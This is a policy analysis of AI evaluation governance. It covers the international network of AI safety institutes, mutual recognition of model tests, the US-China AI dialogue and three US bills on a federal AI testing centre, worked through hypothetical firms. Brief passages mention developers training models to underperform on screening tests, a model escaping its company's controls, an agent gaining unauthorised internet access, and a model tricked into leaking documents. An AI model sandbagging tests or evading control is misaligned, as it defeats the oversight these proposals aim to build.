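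Smaller institutes are unlikely to get much access to models before release, since even the British institute couldn't get early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A government with a large market could make access a condition of sale, but a developer might choose not to sell in a small one. Smaller institutes can still download open-weight models, buy access to closed ones with the safeguards on, and read other institutes' results. They will usually learn of a danger after release, but the information can still help a hospital that hasn't yet bought the model.

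### A network that changed its name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them. The mission statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), described the members as "technical organisations". The network coordinates their work but has no power over AI companies.

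American, British and Singaporean experts had led a first joint test before the launch, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when it should have answered from a supplied text.

The most useful result was that small differences in testing method could change the scores, even though everyone was testing the same model.

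For example, one institute could report how often an agent completes a task on a single attempt, and another how often it does so eight times in a row. A minister comparing the reports would think one country had tested a far more capable model. The exercise was a pilot on fairly harmless subjects, so it couldn't show how much harder comparison becomes when the questions are secret.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and said a good deal about trust and adoption. The American centre had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, so the network's new name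 probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The ten members were still working together in 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first guide to best practice. It covers how private evaluators should define what they are testing, choose settings and scoring rules that others can match, draw out a model's full capabilities, and keep proper logs. That addresses the problem the first joint test exposed, though it took more than a year and a half. The next guidance will focus on agents.

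### Five procedures or one

Suppose five countries each require their own test before a model goes on sale. Each test takes three weeks and costs the developer $500,000 in staff time. If the countries test one after another, the developer spends $2.5 million and waits 15 weeks. Under mutual recognition, where each country accepts the others' results, the developer spends $500,000 and waits three weeks.

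For a company with annual revenue of $20 million, mutual recognition would cut the cost from 12.5% of revenue to 2.5%, which should appeal to both deregulators and competition authorities. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cost would be negligible with or without mutual recognition.

But the four tests it removes have some value. If each tester has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, two testers will both miss it 9% of the time, and all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. A second test may therefore be worth another $500,000, but a fifth almost certainly isn't.

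The second tester should use a different method, since two testers with the same method will tend to miss the same flaws. But the network is trying to make its members' methods more alike. It could instead standardise how institutes report results and let each choose how to look for flaws.

Suppose five countries must accept one another's test results, but four of their institutes miss 10% of serious flaws and the fifth misses 60%. A careless developer would take its model to the fifth. The countries could prevent this by assigning institutes at random and checking one another's work. For example, they might give every institute a model with a planted flaw and stop recognising results from those that repeatedly fail to find it.

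A national institute might test its own country's developers less strictly, as a French institute might with Mistral or a Canadian one with Cohere. Barring institutes from testing domestic developers would keep the US centre, which can draw on classified knowledge, from testing most frontier models. It would be better to let the home institute test first and have a foreign one repeat part of the work. That needs the home government's cooperation, which Washington may not give, since the White House reportedly asked companies in September to withhold new models from British testers.

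The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons or ways to get past safeguards. This is sensible, but a foreign government would have to trust a score without seeing the questions. Two close allies could show each other a sample in confidence. However, the American hacking benchmark is classified, so even Britain might see little of it, and Kenya would probably see nothing. Countries may therefore recognise each other's tests for ordinary faults, such as invented medical advice, long before they recognise tests for the most dangerous abilities.

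Governments could make this easier by recognising each other's measurements without promising to reach the same decisions. For example, Japan and the EU might both accept a British finding that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Japan could then issue guidance while the EU ordered the developer to reduce the risk. American officials have instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules, so they could accept shared measurements more easily than joint decisions.

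### A network, a standards body or inspectors

Governments could organise international testing through a network of institutes, a standards body, or a treaty that creates a body with inspectors.

| | Network of national institutes | Standards body | Treaty body with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Shared methods and joint tests | Written standards that laws and contracts can cite | Findings about whether countries keep their promises |
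| Who must comply | Nobody | Nobody, until a law or a customer requires it | Countries that ratify the treaty |
| Best argument for it | It can start with the willing and change its methods quickly | One standard can replace many national ones, and firms outside the leading group can help to write it | It could check developers whose own government would rather not |
| Best argument against it | Members can leave, and the most important one may withhold its models | It is slow, and the largest companies can send the most experts | It needs the consent of the countries it would most restrict |

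For now, the network has an advantage over standards bodies because the science is still changing. A standards committee that fixed a test in 2024 might have designed it for chatbots, just before agents became important. But ten governments don't represent the rest of the world. Araujo and colleagues, quoted by Iyer, suggested pairing the institutes' technical skill with the "legitimacy and representation" of international organisations. For example, the institutes could develop a test and try it for a year, then pass it to a standards body in which India and China also have a vote.

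A treaty would have the most force if it worked. Voluntary testers can't examine a model that a developer and its government want to hide, whereas treaty inspectors might at least have a right to ask for access. But inspectors need something they can measure, as nuclear inspectors do when they weigh uranium, and AI testers only agreed on their first guide to best practice in 2026. Inspectors would also see trade secrets and possibly military ones, and the leading countries would worry about who else might learn them.

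Many governments would also fear that common rules would keep today's AI leaders ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. A government that hopes to have its own frontier developer one day could reasonably refuse a similar bargain for AI.

Whether the fear is justified depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leading country trains models with 100 units of computing power and a follower uses 40.

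If a treaty let each country increase its computing by half every year, a leader starting with 100 units would have about 338 after three years, while a follower starting with 40 would have 135 and could never catch up. If the treaty instead capped every country at 150 units, the leader would reach the cap first and the follower could then draw level. A testing requirement would not lock in either country's position, unless it cost so much that only the leader could afford it. Countries that are behind therefore have good reason to oppose a common limit on growth, but much less reason to oppose a common cap or testing requirement.

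### Washington and Beijing

On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The dialogue is neither a treaty nor a joint testing programme.

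After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the next day, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

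The incident channel needs a threshold for alerts, and experts who spoke to VOA described different ones. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested an alert when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shut down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

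Triolo also said that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff, who could come from existing safety institutes. Public statements by mid-November did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

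The talks may eventually cover testing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say that either country would let the other test its models.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so neither side can easily hold the other to it. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global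 Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of early December, neither government seems to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Rivalry between the United States and China limits what their talks can achieve. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

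A joint test of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might still be possible. Each country's experts could run the same questions on the model and compare scores, much as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024. The governments could treat any difference in scores as a technical question rather than a political one, and neither would have to hand over an unreleased model.

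## Drafting a mandate: the American bills and four test cases

Three proposals in Congress would give the US centre the statute it lacks, but they would give it quite different roles. The centre would mainly write guidance under one, test models by agreement under another, and also license private auditors under the third.

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* came first. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 February with one colleague from each party. An earlier version had cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but in early September PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, still listed the new bill only as introduced.

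The House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has gone further. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Californian Republican who earlier tried to fund the centre. The House science committee approved it on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They never introduced it as a single bill, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that they split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a vote on a combined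 bill in December.

None of these proposals seems to have passed either chamber by early December. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, though they could reuse the wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

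### The clauses side by side

The House bill's clauses below come from a text dated 16 June, nine days before the committee vote, so members may have amended some of them.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 17 functions, mostly voluntary guidance and testing methods | Eight duties, centred on testing frontier systems for risks to national and economic security | 27 duties, including tests, standards and licensing verifiers |
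| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | The centre's own tests are voluntary; private audits are compulsory for large developers |
| Funding | None authorised in the section on the centre | $20 million a year authorised | $100 million a year authorised for three years, plus fees |
| Location | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of moving it | Commerce Department |
| Leadership | NIST's director is responsible | The commerce secretary appoints a director, with no fixed term or protection from removal | The same |
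| Publication | Aggregated, anonymous information, if NIST's director chooses | Results on individual models, if the centre's director chooses | Regular summaries of audit findings; no rule for the centre's own tests |
| Seconded staff | Oversight and audits of temporary fellows | No limits | Each fellow certifies that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions" |
| Licensed verifiers | None | None | Yes |
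| State law | No override | No override | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Expiry | None in the section on the centre | After five years | After three years |

The Senate bill is closest to what the White House has said it wants. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk. Obernolte argued at the same hearing that the centre's tests were essential for other regulators and that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency.

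The sums in the table are authorisations. When Congress authorises $100 million a year, it approves that level of spending in principle, but a separate appropriations act has to provide the money. If the draft became law and Congress again appropriated $10 million, the centre would have a tenth of its authorised budget to carry out 27 duties.

Obernolte has said that the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Lawmakers tried to raise the House bill's figure towards that amount. Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped them, because such bills cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

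The draft's fee clause would let the centre charge verifiers and large developers enough to cover its costs, and spend the income without waiting for an appropriation. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. A fee in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but the centre would still depend on the companies it oversees for funding.

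Both House texts would let the centre pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which should help it compete with AI companies for staff. But the House bill says the secretary may appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", and the subsection covers all the centre's staff. The sponsors probably meant to limit only the number of highly paid experts and should say so, because a court could apply the limit to the whole office.

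### Federal licences for verifiers

Only the Great American AI Act would make developers submit to outside scrutiny. An organisation applying to become a verifier would send the centre a plan describing its tests and audit methods. The centre's director could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods could deal with each catastrophic risk the draft lists.

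Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as in Illinois would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would audit the developer every six months, with access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, and report directly to the centre. The developer could reject the verifier's recommendations, but it would have to tell the centre what it planned to do instead, and the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough.

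The verifier would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and, unlike an auditor in Illinois, would also judge whether the framework was good enough. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, which would create conflicts of interest.

The draft's standard for acceptable risk is also weak. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk. A competitor's model with the same risk but only $5 billion of benefits would fail. The standard therefore favours developers that already have many customers. A better standard would require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected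 to prevent.

The rules on losing a licence could discourage verifiers from reporting their own mistakes. A verifier that discovers its earlier approval was wrong must tell the centre within seven days. But the centre must revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out not to have been safe enough, so a verifier that reports its mistake could lose its licence. Congress could limit revocation to verifiers that were careless or hid what they knew, though carelessness would be harder to prove.

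If a model that verifiers had approved caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue them except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because the damages from one such lawsuit could exceed everything a small audit firm owned. But this protection makes the licence, and the rules for losing it, the main check on bad audits.

The timetable is also tight. The draft allows 60 days to set up the centre and another three months to appoint its director. That could leave seven months to write the rules, license the verifiers and let developers hire them. The scheme expires after three years, which would leave time for about four rounds of audits.

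In return for federal oversight, developers would be exempt from state laws that specifically regulate how they build models. States could still enforce general laws and rules on how people use AI. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the exemption would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal audit reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

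The override would take effect at once, but large developers would have up to a year to write and publish a federal safety framework. In the meantime, there might be no state or federal requirement to have one. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect, though developers would then have to follow several sets of rules for another year.

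The override is also the draft's biggest political problem. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Transformer reports that the clause was too broad for most Democrats.

### A small firm with an open-weight model

Hazel, an imaginary company with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue, plans to publish the weights of a new model in three weeks. Its engineers suspect that the model could help someone design a pathogen.

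None of the three proposals would require a test before the release. Under the Senate and House bills, the centre could ask for access, but Hazel could refuse. The House bill would at least require the centre to define frontier systems by what they can do, so a small firm's model could qualify. The draft's duties don't apply to developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

Even if Hazel had $60 million in revenue and had trained the model with enough computing power, the draft would only require it to publish a report by the day of release. The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework. But only companies with revenue above $500 million have to write a framework, so Hazel could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments.

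Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would change the outcome. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

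A right of access like this should apply to any model above a capability threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The centre could publish an automated screening test that any developer could run in a day, and require full access only to models that scored above a set level. Some developers would train their models to do badly on the test, so the centre would need to repeat the screening on a random sample and punish false reports.

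Fixed testing times protect small firms from slow officials, but a 60-day wait would still cost Hazel about $3.3 million if it spends $20 million a year. The automatic right to release is more dangerous for open weights, because Hazel can't take them back if testers find a problem on day 61. For open models, Congress could let the government ask a judge for one more short extension, but only if the early results were alarming. Hazel could then face a longer delay.

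Gottheimer's bill would also generally make release depend on following the agency's recommendations, which is close to a licensing system. A legislature could adopt the bill's access and deadline provisions without this condition, but Hazel could then publish its model's weights even after the agency reported that the model was dangerous.

### A leading laboratory refuses access

Cedar, with annual revenue of $20 billion, ends its voluntary agreement with the centre a week before launching its most capable model.

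The Senate and House bills would change little. Both say they give the centre no new enforcement power. The House bill would let its director complain directly to the National Security Council and attend any interagency White House meetings on AI policy. That could matter if the president cared about the refusal, but Cedar could still launch on time.

Under the Great American AI Act, Cedar could keep the centre's testers out but would have to admit its own licensed verifier. The centre could order an extra audit and demand the verifier's supporting material. If Cedar shut out the verifier, it could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Cedar earns about $55 million a day, so it might prefer to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to order Cedar to comply, and a court order would be much harder to ignore. If the attorney general did nothing, a state attorney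 general who had joined the scheme could sue.

Cedar's verifier might not be able to judge the model's most dangerous abilities, though. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A direct right of access for the centre would solve this. For example, a developer might have to supply any version of the model the centre requested, including one without refusal training, within five working days and keep it available for 20 working days. A fine of up to 1% of annual revenue, or $200 million for Cedar, would deter developers better than a fixed sum.

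The testing period should start only when the centre has what it asked for. Otherwise, Cedar could send a version with its safeguards on and wait for the deadline to pass. But the centre could abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more, so it should have to list anything missing within two days.

Compulsory access has other drawbacks. Government computers holding unreleased models would attract thieves, and Cedar's engineers would probably be less open with the testers. Cedar should also be able to ask a judge to narrow an excessive demand, although a ruling could take longer than the test.

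### An unwelcome result

Federal agencies have just bought a model for 200,000 employees. The centre then finds that an outsider can trick the model into revealing the documents it has read. Officials ask the centre not to publish the result.

The Senate bill would make it easy to keep test results secret. It lets NIST's director release aggregated information that doesn't identify companies, and it lets the company that supplies information decide what is confidential. The House bill lets the centre's director publish an evaluation of a named model "as the Director determines appropriate". But the commerce secretary could dismiss a director who published something embarrassing, and no one would have to explain why a result stayed secret. Neither bill would have prohibited the instruction to stop publishing that the centre received in June 2026.

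The Great American AI Act exempts audit reports from public disclosure but lets state attorneys general obtain them on request, so a president couldn't easily keep a report from officials of another party. The provision wouldn't help in this case, because the finding comes from the centre's own test rather than an audit.

Publication by default would require the centre to publish a summary of every completed test within 90 days, removing only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The centre would list the reason for each redaction and send the full version to the relevant committees in Congress. In this case, the public would learn that the model leaked documents but not how to trigger the leak, and the developer would have three months to fix the flaw.

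Attackers could learn from even a careful summary that the weakness exists. A company might also stop volunteering its models for testing if it knew the results would become public. Publication by default therefore works best when the institute also has a right of access to the models.

The director would also need some protection from dismissal. A statute could give the post a five-year term and allow removal only for causes such as neglect of duty or misconduct. But a mediocre director would then be hard to replace.

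The courts might not let Congress protect the centre's director from dismissal by the president either. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't do this for the single head of a powerful consumer protection agency. The Court left room to protect lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. A director who only ran tests might fit that description, but one who also wrote rules and licensed verifiers probably wouldn't.

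A weaker clause would require the secretary to send Congress written reasons 30 days before removing the director. The White House could still have removed Collin Burns in April, but it would have had to give its reasons while he was still in the job. A determined administration might ignore the requirement or give vague reasons.

### One company's product off the market

Maple's new model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and officials want to restrict it because of that result. Two rivals already sell models that would complete 31% and 28% of the same tasks, but the centre has never tested those models on them.

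Restricting Maple alone would do little for security, because a criminal could switch to a rival's model the same day, but it would send Maple's customers to its rivals. None of the three proposals lets the centre restrict Maple's model, but other officials could use the centre's finding to do so. The Commerce Department has already shown that it can restrict models through export law.

Both House texts offer Maple some protection by barring federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the centre to regulate that company's related activities. But it isn't clear whether this covers a score that the centre worked out itself. And if Maple told the centre that its model was escaping the company's controls, Maple could argue that the clause barred officials from acting on the warning. Congress could add an exception for imminent danger to life, though companies would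 probably become more guarded.

The proposals do less to prevent favouritism in choosing what to test. The House bill lets the director assess "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and requires consultation with AI developers before the centre publishes standards, so Maple's rivals could help write the standards used to judge Maple. The Senate bill is better here because its consultative group must include companies of all sizes, researchers and civil society. The draft would require regular audits of every large developer, but verifiers could use different methods, so Maple might fail a test that its rivals never took.

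Published selection criteria would make it harder to single out Maple. Another Republican bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need published criteria and a majority vote to open an investigation. The centre could similarly publish how a model's capabilities, number of users and open weights affect its selection. Developers might then design their releases to avoid selection, so the centre should also choose some models at random.

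Criteria for choosing which models to test wouldn't ensure equal treatment afterwards. The law could end any restriction based on one of the centre's findings after 30 days unless the centre has run the same test on comparable models already on sale. Officials could still act quickly against a real danger, but they would soon have to explain why Maple's 30% was unacceptable and a rival's 31% wasn't. The rule would take up testers' time, and might lead officials to restrict three models when they had meant to restrict one.

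None of the texts requires the centre to consult a competition authority. Requiring it to ask the Federal Trade Commission for a published comment would add a few days and could show whether the restriction favoured Maple's rivals. But the commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, so he might be reviewing a decision he had helped to make. The centre could also ask state attorneys general for comments, although they too have political interests.

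Suppose, finally, that an engineer on loan from one of Maple's rivals had run the test. The House bill wouldn't prevent this, and even calls for the centre to make recommendations on recruiting through temporary assignments from outside government. The draft is only slightly better. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the fellow and the agency's head must both certify that the fellow won't perform inherently governmental functions. The engineer could still run every test and leave an official to sign the conclusion.

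A stricter rule would keep seconded staff from testing their employer's models or those of its direct rivals. But there are only about five frontier developers, so an engineer from one of them could not test any of their models. The centre could instead let seconded engineers design methods and build software while permanent staff ran the tests and wrote up the results. It would lose some of the engineers' skill during testing, when it was most useful, and would need enough money to hire permanent testers.

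### When the law runs out

Under the Great American AI Act, the centre's legal basis, the audits and the override of state law would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The House bill's provisions would expire after five years.

An expiry date forces Congress to review the law, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly. But Congress can end the centre by failing to agree on a renewal, even if most members want to keep it. A short life also makes recruitment harder, and in the law's final year a developer might prefer to delay an audit and hope the law lapses.

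A review date would avoid some of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could report after 30 months on the serious flaws the centre had found, the delays it had caused and the costs to small firms. The centre would continue unless Congress voted to close it. But Congress could ignore the report, and an ineffective centre might survive for decades.

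Congress could combine both approaches by making the centre permanent and letting only the audits and the override expire. Developers would then lose their protection from state laws on the same day that safety advocates lost the audits, so both would have a reason to negotiate a renewal.
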